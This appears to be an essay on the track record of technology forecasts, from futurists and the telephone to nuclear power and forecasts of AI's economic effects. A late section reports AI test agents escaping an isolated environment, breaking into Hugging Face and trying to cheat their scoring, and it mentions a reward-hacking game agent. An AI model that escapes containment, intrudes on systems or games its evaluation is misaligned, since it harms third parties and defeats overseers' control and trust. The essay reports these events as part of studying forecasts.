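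Forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often as ten-year ones (36% against 34%), but the scoring rule allows longer forecasts a wider margin of error. A ten-year forecast counts as a success if the event falls within a six-year period, and a 30-year forecast if it falls within an 18-year period. If 30-year forecasts succeed only about as often with three times the margin, their errors are probably about three times as large.

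Mullins also reports that, among the 236 forecasts whose events took place within the period studied, forecasters were as likely to be too early as too late. The average leaves out forecasts of events that have not happened, because nobody can calculate how many years early they were. Including them would make the forecasters look more optimistic.

### Three science-fiction writers

Tyler Cowen once asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and warned against choosing only those who are famous for having been right. In response, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for other reasons. He paid a small firm, Arb Research, to score their predictions, and published his interpretation of the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

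Arb collected about a third of the three writers' nonfiction and looked for every technology prediction in it. Among the predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, 171 were right, 218 were wrong, and 69 were ambiguous. Excluding the ambiguous ones, 44% were right, very close to Kahn and Wiener's score. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on the screens of their telephones, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that people would be able to reach their friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where they were, but he also imagined huge factories using fusion power to extract metals from the sea before 2000.

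Karnofsky thinks this record is respectable. The writers were guessing with little effort, and many of their predictions were detailed and far from obvious, yet they still got almost half right. He sees the same 40% to 50% accuracy in several other studies. Past forecasters often looked foolish because they claimed too much certainty, but he argues that critics are wrong to conclude that they had nothing useful to say. People who forecast AI today put in much more work and state their probabilities. Even if they do no better than Asimov, he argues, a claim as important as theirs would deserve serious attention.

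His distinction between overconfidence and ignorance is a good one. But a score of 44% on one list does not mean the next prediction has a 44% chance of being right, because that depends so much on how hard the prediction is. On the predictions that Arb rated most difficult, Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Clarke 14 of 24, while Heinlein got 1 of 17. A reader in 1965 had no obvious way of knowing which of the three to trust. Karnofsky also had a stake in the answer, since he had already argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. And readers may have kept buying these writers' books partly because their predictions held up, in which case Karnofsky did select for accuracy to some extent.

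### How scoring changes the result

Ray Kurzweil claims that 86% of his predictions have come true. That figure includes 115 of 147 counted as correct and another 12 counted as "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two out. Karnofsky describes two projects that scored predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Of the predictions for 2009, about as many were at least weakly true as were false. Of those for 2019, almost three times as many were false as true. A software engineer checked a list of predictions that an admirer had cited in support of the 86% figure and found that only 7% were right as written.

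Such gaps are possible because most predictions are vague. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 prediction that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, which many people in 1964 would have thought required a very high IQ, but the computer could do nothing else. A friendly scorer and a hostile one could therefore disagree about whether the prediction came true without either misreading it. A 1977 forecast that the average American car would get 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 leaves much less room for disagreement, though scorers might still argue about what counts as a car.

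Context helps only a little in judging whether a forecast was right. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong because a nearby passage, in which an elderly aunt retires to the Moon, suggested he meant travel for ordinary people. One reader objected that Heinlein deserved credit for writing this eight years before the first satellite.

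Scores also depend on how scorers treat ambiguous predictions. The three writers' score of 44% would fall to 37% if all 69 of the predictions Arb found ambiguous counted as wrong, and rise to 52% if they all counted as right. Spicer, in *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, had a language model rescore one of Asimov's articles. Of the ten predictions that both the model and Arb's team had identified, seven got the same score, and the model was generally harsher. This may overstate how well two independent scorers would agree, because Spicer adjusted the instructions to bring the model closer to Arb.

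The choice of forecasts also affects the score. Mullins's researchers could check 57% of the forecasts they extracted, probably the ones for which some agency publishes figures. Such figures often change slowly, which makes them easier to predict. The engineer who gave Kurzweil 7% took most of his futurists from a list on Wikipedia, and none of those he could score did better than 10%. He then added some people he remembered as accurate, including a programmer whose predictions about software were about half right. He credits their detailed knowledge of their own field, which is plausible, but he picked them because they had been right.

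Muehlhauser found so many problems of this kind that he learned little from the old forecasts. Hardly any forecasters said how confident they were, and few had much reason to be careful, since nobody planned to check their forecasts. He thinks the best evidence would come from new forecasts with precise wording and stated probabilities, but it would take ten years or more to get the results.

### Predicting an invention and predicting its effects

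For predicting the consequences of AI, which kinds of past forecasts were right matters more than how many were. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser gives his impression from reading many old predictions, without counting how many came true. He thinks futurists were fairly good at predicting what would become technically feasible, and much better than the educated opinion of their day, though they often expected it too soon. But he thinks they showed little ability to predict the long-term social consequences, or which feasible things people would want to buy.

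Arb's data allow a rough count. Its scorers separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or with culture. Subtracting the first group from the totals that Karnofsky gives leaves the second:

| Writer | What technology could do | Its interaction with the economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 right (73%) | 12 of 37 right (32%) |
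| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| All three | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three writers were worse at predicting effects, which supports Muehlhauser's impression. But 35% accuracy is better than "little ability" suggests, unless many of those predictions were easy. Clarke made nearly two-thirds of them, so the overall figure mostly reflects his record.

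These 173 predictions are also most of the scored evidence on the question. Albright's list consists of innovations. Mullins's forecasts about the economy and population mostly predict totals, such as a country's output in 2000, rather than how a particular technology would affect them. The annual State of AI Report found that its own one-year forecasts were more accurate about technology than about governments, though it graded them itself.

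The best-designed study of social forecasts is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts precise questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over five years. A random guess would be right a third of the time, which gave Tetlock a fair baseline. Muehlhauser checked the common claim that Tetlock's work proves experts do no better than chance five years ahead, and found that accuracy fell towards chance over three to five years, but by less than he had expected. Tetlock's questions are about politics and economics, so they too are little help in judging forecasts about the effects of inventions.

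Even the distinction between feasibility and effects is unclear. Kahn and Wiener's forecast about digging with nuclear explosives was one of their worst, yet such digging was feasible when they made it. In 1962 the United States had tested the idea by blowing a crater almost 400 metres wide in the Nevada desert. The forecast failed because the explosions spread radioactive dust, which people would not accept for the sake of a cheaper canal. Kahn and Wiener misjudged the public, so a panel that scores the forecast as a mistake about technology is misclassifying it.

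Few forecasts of social effects have been scored, so the detail has to come from individual cases. The telephone and nuclear energy are useful cases because people wrote down many predictions about them early on, and some of those predictions were very good.

### The telephone

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in March 1876 under the title "Improvement in Telegraphy". His assistant, Thomas Watson, recalled many years later that Bell's backers offered the patents to Western Union, the giant telegraph company, for $100,000 the following winter, and that its president refused. (The scornful internal memo that people often quote seems to be a later invention.)

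Western Union had some good reasons to refuse the telephone. The telephone of 1876 worked badly over long distances, which was where Western Union made its money. There were no exchanges yet, so a customer could speak only to whoever was at the other end of the same wire. Elisha Gray, a telegraph expert who nearly beat Bell to the patent, wrote in 1875 that a talking telegraph had no commercial value at present, because existing methods could send more business over a line. He was right that the telegraph could carry more messages, but that comparison mattered little to most of the telephone's eventual customers, who had never had a telegraph at home and could not have operated one.

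Western Union changed its mind about the telephone within about a year and set up its own telephone company, with a better transmitter designed by Thomas Edison. Bell's company sued for patent infringement, and in 1879 Western Union gave up the business, which by then had about 56,000 telephones, in return for a share of Bell's rental income. Bell's patents made the bad forecast very expensive, even though Western Union had corrected it quickly.

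Bell's own forecast was much better. In March 1878 he wrote to a group of British investors that telephone wires might one day run to homes, shops and factories, as gas and water pipes already did, and meet at a central office that could connect any two of them. He also expected wires to join the central offices of different cities, so that people in distant parts of a country could talk. This is a fair description of the network of 1915, when Americans could first telephone from New York to San Francisco. Bell could already draw on the example of a small commercial exchange, which had opened in Connecticut two months earlier. He was also trying to raise money, so he had a reason to describe a large market whether or not he believed in it.

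The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool collected early predictions about the telephone in *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). He concluded that the best ones came from people who combined technical knowledge with a close interest in the market, such as Alexander Graham Bell and Theodore Vail, who built up the Bell company. They had to consider who would pay for telephone service and how much, as well as what the technology could do.

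A forecast can come true partly because the forecaster's employer helps to make it true. In 1879 William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, told a committee of Parliament that Britain had less need of telephones than America because it had plenty of messenger boys. His forecast seemed correct for decades. In 1914 the United States had nearly ten telephones for every hundred people, while Britain had fewer than two. But the Post Office also ran the telegraphs, and it used its licences and charges to protect them from competition from the telephone.

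Even the Bell companies missed one of the telephone's main uses. The sociologist Claude Fischer has shown that for decades they sold it as a tool for business and for running a household, and treated chatting as a misuse. In 1909 a manager in Seattle had someone listen to a sample of calls from a residential exchange, and classed 30% of them as idle gossip, which he hoped to reduce. The industry knew that customers used the telephone to chat, but did not recognise this as something to sell until the 1920s, when it began to advertise the telephone as a way of keeping up with friends and family.

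The effect on cities was even harder to predict, because the telephone had two opposing effects. In 1908 John J. Carty, AT&T's chief engineer, argued that the telephone had made the skyscraper possible. Without it, he said, the lifts needed to carry messengers would leave little room for offices. Pool accepted that telephones helped to crowd offices together in city centres. But they also let a company move its factory to the suburbs and still give it orders from downtown. An observer in 1880 could have worked out both effects from knowing that people no longer had to meet or send a messenger. To know which would be stronger, she would also have needed to predict the car, land prices and zoning rules.

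### Nuclear energy

By 1909 physicists knew that radioactive atoms release roughly a million times as much energy, for their weight, as any fuel. The chemist Frederick Soddy explained this to the public in *The Interpretation of Radium*. H. G. Wells read the book and wrote a novel, *The World Set Free* (1914). In the novel, scientists learn to release the energy at will in 1933, engines run on it by the 1950s, and aeroplanes destroy the world's great cities with what Wells called "atomic bombs".

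The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* in 1932. In September 1933 he saw a newspaper report of a speech by Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, who had dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Within weeks Szilard thought of a way to do it. If a neutron could split an atom so that it released two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would grow by itself. He did not know which element would behave like this, but he applied for a patent in 1934. In 1936 he gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he saw that the reaction might be used to make a bomb. German chemists split uranium at the end of 1938, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb less than seven years later.

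Wells was guessing about atomic bombs, and he got much of it wrong. His bombs burn for days instead of exploding once, and his war leads quickly to a peaceful world government. His forecasts about weapons were not reliable in general. In 1901 he had written that he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocate its crew. Szilard had better reasons for his forecast, because he knew roughly how much energy was available and had a specific mechanism that could release it. A kilogram of uranium that splits completely gives off nearly 20 million times the energy of a kilogram of TNT, so even a very inefficient bomb could destroy a city. The bomb could also be expensive, because a government at war would pay almost anything for it.

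Scientists also foresaw some of the bomb's political consequences. In June 1945 a committee that included Szilard and was led by the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would lead to an arms race, and that other countries might need only three or four years to catch up. The committee reasoned that Soviet physicists already understood the basic science, and that an explosion would prove to everyone that a bomb worked. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

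Predictions of what would follow from the arms race were much worse. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called it a certainty that some nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. Three years later President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. No country has used one in war since 1945, and only six had openly tested one by the end of the 1970s. The warnings may have helped prevent what they predicted, since fears like Kennedy's led to the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Their spread was still somewhat predictable, since specialists did better than generalists at forecasting it in the longest-range forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues published in 2023. The specialists did no better at forecasting changes to borders.

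Early forecasts about nuclear power were too optimistic. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians disagree about whether he meant ordinary reactors or nuclear fusion. In the early 1970s the Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but it had only 104 that year.

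Muehlhauser also quotes a 1967 forecast that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The 1970 figure is so low that it must refer to nuclear power alone. By 2000 the European Union had many more members than the Community had in 1967, but only about a third of the predicted nuclear capacity.

Some people saw at the time that very cheap power was unlikely. In the early 1950s C. G. Suits, General Electric's director of research, warned that atomic power would be expensive. The economists Sam Schurr and Jacob Marschak, in *Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* (1950), examined its possible uses industry by industry and expected fairly modest effects. Simple arithmetic is enough to see why. Suppose fuel makes up 40% of the cost of generating electricity, and generation makes up 60% of a customer's bill, with the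 rest going on wires and administration. Free fuel would then cut the bill by 24% (0.4 × 0.6), if a reactor cost no more to build than a coal plant. Reactors cost more, and in the United States their cost rose severalfold between the late 1960s and the 1980s as designs changed and safety rules tightened. Nuclear power therefore lacked the falling costs that Albright thinks made computing predictable.

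An estimate like this could instead have been too low. Counting only the coal that electric motors saved, for example, would have missed most of their value to factories. Very cheap power might also have led to unforeseen uses, but power never became cheap enough to test this.

### What the good forecasts had in common

Bell and Szilard both predicted a large improvement in something people already did and paid for, which was sending messages in Bell's case and bombing cities in Szilard's. Each also had a rough idea of how his invention would work, and needed only a few more steps to go right. The 1945 committee had to predict how one government would respond to an obvious threat, which is easier than predicting how millions of households will use a new machine.

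The forecasts that failed usually depended on a long series of choices by many people, or on a price that nobody knew yet. Whether suburbs would grow faster than city centres depended on both. Unlike the atomic bomb, which only had to work, nuclear power also had to be cheaper than coal. Strauss's forecast failed for this reason, even though electricity was a familiar product with plenty of willing buyers.

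This pattern comes from a few famous cases, and it would have misled people about the airship. A reader of Muehlhauser's post points out that writers predicted for many years that airships would capture cities and sink navies. Governments already fought wars and would pay for new weapons, and the first prototype had flown in the mid-nineteenth century. But airships turned out to be slow, fragile and easy to shoot down because of details such as wind drag and frame strength. Such details mattered much less for Szilard's bomb, which had millions of times more energy than it needed to beat its rivals.

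## How forecasts of AI's own effects have fared

Most forecasts of AI's effects extend too far into the future to check yet. But two famous predictions about jobs are at least ten years old, and since 2022 organised groups of forecasters have answered precise questions about AI, and some of those answers can now be checked.

### Two old predictions about jobs

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the computer scientist Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70%. With help from other machine-learning researchers, they first judged whether machines would be able to do each of 70 occupations. They then used an algorithm to find features that the safe occupations shared, such as a need for originality or persuasion. From those features, it calculated a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations.

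Many newspapers reported that Frey and Osborne had forecast the disappearance of nearly half of all jobs. Frey and Osborne claimed only that machines would be able to do those jobs, perhaps within a decade or two, and declined to predict how many jobs firms would automate. American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013, which counts against the forecast the newspapers reported but doesn't contradict the claim about what machines would be able to do.

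Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has held up less well. They gave accountants a 94% chance of automation, but software developers and writers about 4%. Language models now write a great deal of code and text, so many of the jobs that look most exposed today are ones they considered safe. The mistake was reasonable, because no machine in 2013 could write a decent page, but it concerned capabilities, which forecasters usually predict better than effects.

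Forecasts depended as much on the method as on the technology. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated for the OECD that only 9% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They looked at the tasks individual workers did, and found that many people in occupations thought to be at high risk spent part of their time on things machines did badly, such as dealing with customers.

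Researchers now have much better evidence about what machines can do than Frey and Osborne had, but it doesn't show how many people will lose their jobs. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's attempts at more than 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% in the summer of 2025. If the trend continues, models will do most text-based tasks acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

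In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. According to the New York Times, by 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, and they used AI widely. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been thinking only of reading images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

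Even with a correct forecast of how well AI would read scans, hospitals could not have known how many radiologists they would need. Suppose reading scans takes up 40% of a radiologist's time and AI halves it. Each patient then takes 20% less of her time, so she can handle 25% more patients (1/0.8). If doctors also order 25% more scans, which they may well do because results come back sooner, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, hospitals would now have too few.

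### Young workers since 2022

Economists disagree even about effects that AI may already have had. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford track American workers through payroll records in a project called "Canaries in the Coal Mine". In August 2026 they reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread job losses among workers overall.

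Earlier evidence might have led a forecaster to expect the opposite. In 2023 Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer-support workers who used an AI assistant, and found that it raised productivity by 14% on average and by 34% among novices. Firms might hire more beginners if AI makes them more useful, or they might decide that an experienced worker with an AI assistant no longer needs a junior colleague. An experiment could measure the direct effect on a novice's work, but the effect on hiring depended on what thousands of managers decided.

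Lambert and Schindler attribute the gap to remote work instead. Jobs done on a computer are often both exposed to AI and easy to do from home, so the two causes are hard to separate. A firm whose staff rarely meet might plausibly avoid hiring beginners, who learn by sitting near experienced colleagues. A good test would compare young people in exposed in-person jobs, such as reception work, with young people in remote jobs that AI does badly. If AI is the cause, the first group should be doing worse. There may be too few jobs of either kind to give a clear answer.

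Wu finds no spike in graduate unemployment, which is compatible with the Stanford result. Suppose 20 of every 100 young graduates would normally work in exposed jobs, and that employment there is 19% lower than it would have been. About four graduates are then missing from those jobs. If all four find other work, unemployment doesn't change, though they may earn less. If they go back to university, they don't count as unemployed either. Unemployment rises, by about four percentage points, only if they keep looking and find nothing. A forecaster who predicted in 2022 that AI would hurt young graduates could therefore be judged right or wrong, depending on which statistic she had named.

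### Small gains or explosive growth

Forecasts of economic growth differ far more than forecasts about jobs. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) estimates that AI will raise productivity by a total of 0.7% over ten years. The estimate is the product of four figures: the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), the share of those tasks that firms are expected to find profitable to automate within ten years (23%), the saving in labour costs (27%), and labour's share of the cost of the tasks (57%).

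*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses Acemoglu's method and gets 20%. In its experiment, consultants, data analysts and managers used AI models of different ages, and each year of model progress cut task time by 8%. The paper keeps Acemoglu's share of exposed tasks but assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for all of them, which multiplies his answer by about 4.3. It also replaces his 27% saving with a productivity gain of 175%, which multiplies the answer by another 6.5.

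The replacement seems to be partly a mistake, because it treats a 175% gain in productivity as a 175% cost saving, and no firm can save more than 100% of a cost. Someone who becomes 175% more productive does the same work in 1/2.75 of the time, which saves about 64% of her hours. Using 64% lowers the forecast from 20% to about 7%, which is still ten times as large as Acemoglu's.

Both calculations add up savings on tasks people already do. They leave out new products and scientific discoveries, which could make the true figure much higher. They also leave out some possible harms. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that this kind of forecast ignores slow changes in what people collectively know. For example, if workers rely on AI and stop learning their subjects, an early gain in productivity might later shrink.

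Other forecasts are for unprecedented growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. In a model where machines can replace workers completely, growth eventually settles at 18% a year. The table shows what each estimate would amount to if it held for ten years. The first three rows count only the growth that AI adds, while the last two include all growth.

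| Estimate | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% |
| Goldman Sachs | 7% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 20% |
| Growth of 18% a year | 423% |
| Growth of 30% a year | 1,279% |

The main assumption behind the last two rows is that the economy could build its own workers. Today an extra machine usually needs somebody to run it, and the number of people grows slowly, so each further machine adds less output. Suppose instead that machines do all the work and that every $100 of them produces $60 of goods a year. If people spend a third of this on more machines, they add $20 of machines each year. If $5 of the old ones wear out, the stock grows by 15%, and so does output. This growth can continue for as long as there is enough energy, land and material.

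If people still have to do even a tenth of the work, and nothing can substitute for that tenth, it limits growth just as testing and approval limit software releases. Acemoglu is also considering systems similar to those of 2024. So he and Aschenbrenner disagree partly about what AI will be able to do and partly about how quickly the world could use it.

Most economists seem to side with Acemoglu on AI's use, even when asked to imagine very capable systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and 401 members of the public. The economists gave a 61% chance of at least moderate progress by 2030, and even moderate progress meant AI that could do five days of a programmer's work. Yet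 their median forecast of annual growth was 2.5%, only slightly above the usual official forecasts of about 2%.

The economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI could run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial work. Even then, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in 2050. This scenario comes close to the full replacement of workers in the explosive models, so the gap between 3.5% and 18% comes from disagreement about AI's effects. Among other reasons, the economists cited the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, slow reorganisation of firms, ageing populations and trade wars. They did expect other large changes. The share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62.6% to 55%, with AI responsible for about half the fall, and the richest tenth would own 80% of the country's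 wealth.

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the study's finding that differences between the capability scenarios account for only 5.2% of the variance in the economists' forecasts. The rest comes from uncertainty and disagreement about what would happen within each scenario. Knowing exactly which scenario would occur would shrink the typical spread of their forecasts by less than 3% (1 − √0.948). For the rapid scenario alone, their 80% range for growth ran from 1% to 7% a year.

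This is about as direct a test as anyone has made of the idea that knowing what AI can do would tell us little about its effects. However, it measures what economists believe, and they could all be underestimating how much capability matters because they have never seen an economy with machines like these. The American economy grew 2.4% in 2025, which was consistent with every forecast in the table.

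### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers know the technology better than economists do, but their opinions about its effects are no more settled. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Asked to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68% thought the long-run results would more likely be good than bad. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

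These answers are consistent, since a patient can expect an operation to help her and still think it has a 5% chance of killing her. But a researcher's optimism alone doesn't show whether she considers extinction a serious possibility. The majority's optimism is also weak evidence about whether AI's effects will be good or bad, because so many of the optimists consider the opposite outcome possible.

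The answers about dates are harder to defend. The survey's median dates were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first, yet it is 69 years later. Slow adoption should not explain the gap, because both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, though some respondents may have overlooked it. Before the question about all occupations, respondents answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then about the last job machines would learn to do. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to choose later dates.

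A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. The implied wait until machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task was 17 years among respondents asked to name the year, but 34 years among those asked for the probability for particular years. For these reasons, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends replacing the median with a range. By its analysis, the experts give full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

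AI Impacts ran a follow-up survey of 1,580 researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. The median forecast date for every task moved from 2047 to 2042, and the date for every occupation moved from 2116 to 2098, so the gap shrank but was still 56 years. The median probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power rose from 5% to 10%.

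The doubling overstates how much opinion changed. People usually answer such questions with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their minds. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, depending on the question's wording, compared with 51% in the follow-up. Only about a tenth of the researchers invited took part, and AI Impacts thinks people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

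Critics also object that the wording of the extinction question promotes the idea of AI as a threat to human existence, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. There is some evidence that prompting affects the answers. In another study, described by Portfolio, more than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern, and only 3% put existential risk first. But someone can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something more likely, such as false information, which 83% of the researchers in the follow-up considered a substantial or extreme concern.

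Researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers an October 2026 Cybernews survey of 103 researchers, in which 22% said that AGI already existed and 52% that it still required a fundamental breakthrough. About 49% expected AI's long-run effects to be good and 29% bad. The sample is small, but it suggests that researchers would still disagree about the effects of a breakthrough that everybody could see.

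### Forecasters who kept score

Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was meant to make forecasters more careful. For four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts argued in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes.

Some of its short-term questions about AI now have answers. One was whether an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%, but it happened in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on several other tests of AI.

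The tournament's forecasts about effects reach to 2100, so nobody can score them yet, but some are already inconsistent with each other. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* compares answers that the participants gave in a survey just after the tournament. The median expert gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 10% chance by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some experts must have contradicted themselves. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. Their probabilities may still indicate that they thought such growth unlikely, but the difference between 3% and 4% is of little use to a planner.

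The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters every month. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute acknowledges that the panel has been too cautious about capabilities. The median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's problems.

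The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a similar case from the spring of 2026. METR estimates the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The median expert expected this to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

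The panel's views about effects changed much more slowly. It rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. They might be right to move slowly, since effects take longer to appear than test scores, or they might be revising too little after underestimating AI's capabilities. We can't use the scale to tell which, because people will probably still disagree in 2040 about whether AI mattered more than electricity.

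The panel's forecast of private investment in AI also looks far too low. In an early survey, the median expert expected it to reach $260 billion worldwide in 2030. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* puts American private investment alone at $285.9 billion in 2025, though the two figures may not count exactly the same things.

Forecasters who are closer to the AI companies have done better on capabilities. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median participant's forecasts for 2025 in an earlier survey were about right on test scores, too low on the companies' revenue, and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.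 Growth curves can stay close together for years before they separate, so one year's results couldn't show whose long-range view was better.

The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace and that most of its other predictions were on track. This is a good result for such a specific scenario, though it is self-assessed. The graded predictions mostly concern the growth of AI companies and the abilities of their models. The scenario became famous for its endings, in which AI either takes control from people or leaves a small group of them in charge, and its accuracy about 2025 is weak evidence for either.

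Across these groups, AI's capabilities have usually arrived sooner than careful outsiders expected. Forecasts of its effects have erred in both directions, so a forecaster could not correct them by expecting everything sooner. Revenue and investment grew faster than people predicted, but AI did not replace radiologists, and the public took longer than expected to pay attention.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

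In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and how to cheat it.

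Researchers had expected this kind of failure for years. In 2014 the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that an advanced AI system would give people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted. There were already small examples by 2016, when a system OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game learned to collect points by going round in circles and never finished the race. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 54% of researchers called the problem Russell described very important or among the most important in their field.

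No one could have predicted from any of this which company the agents would attack, when, or that hundreds of them would work together. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts that appeared a month before the attack, more experts chose weapons and cyberattacks as a top concern than any other risk, though only 27% did. Some of them may have expected human attackers, as people who worry about AI and cyberattacks usually do, but no human told these agents to break into Hugging Face.

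The general warning deserves some credit, but less than a precise one would. "AI systems will pursue their goals in harmful ways" is so broad that some event was bound to fit it. Russell's version is better because it includes a mechanism, a system pursuing its score at the expense of what people want, and the investigators found that mechanism in this case. His version was also specific enough to be useful. OpenAI had put the agents in an isolated environment, so it had evidently considered that they might do something dangerous, but it misjudged how well the isolation would hold.

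The attack also had indirect effects that were harder to predict. SMARTmania reports that the debate about AI's risks grew stronger after July, and that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both supported slower development. The forecasters who had expected the public to take more notice in 2025 may have been wrong mainly about the year.

### Estimates of catastrophe

The same debate spread the term "P(doom)" beyond AI circles. It means the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists estimates from people who have worked at the leading companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there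 was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

The three men each answered a different question, so the gap between 10% and 70% does not show how much they disagree. Other groups give much lower figures. Grace and colleagues report that in the 2022 tournament the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

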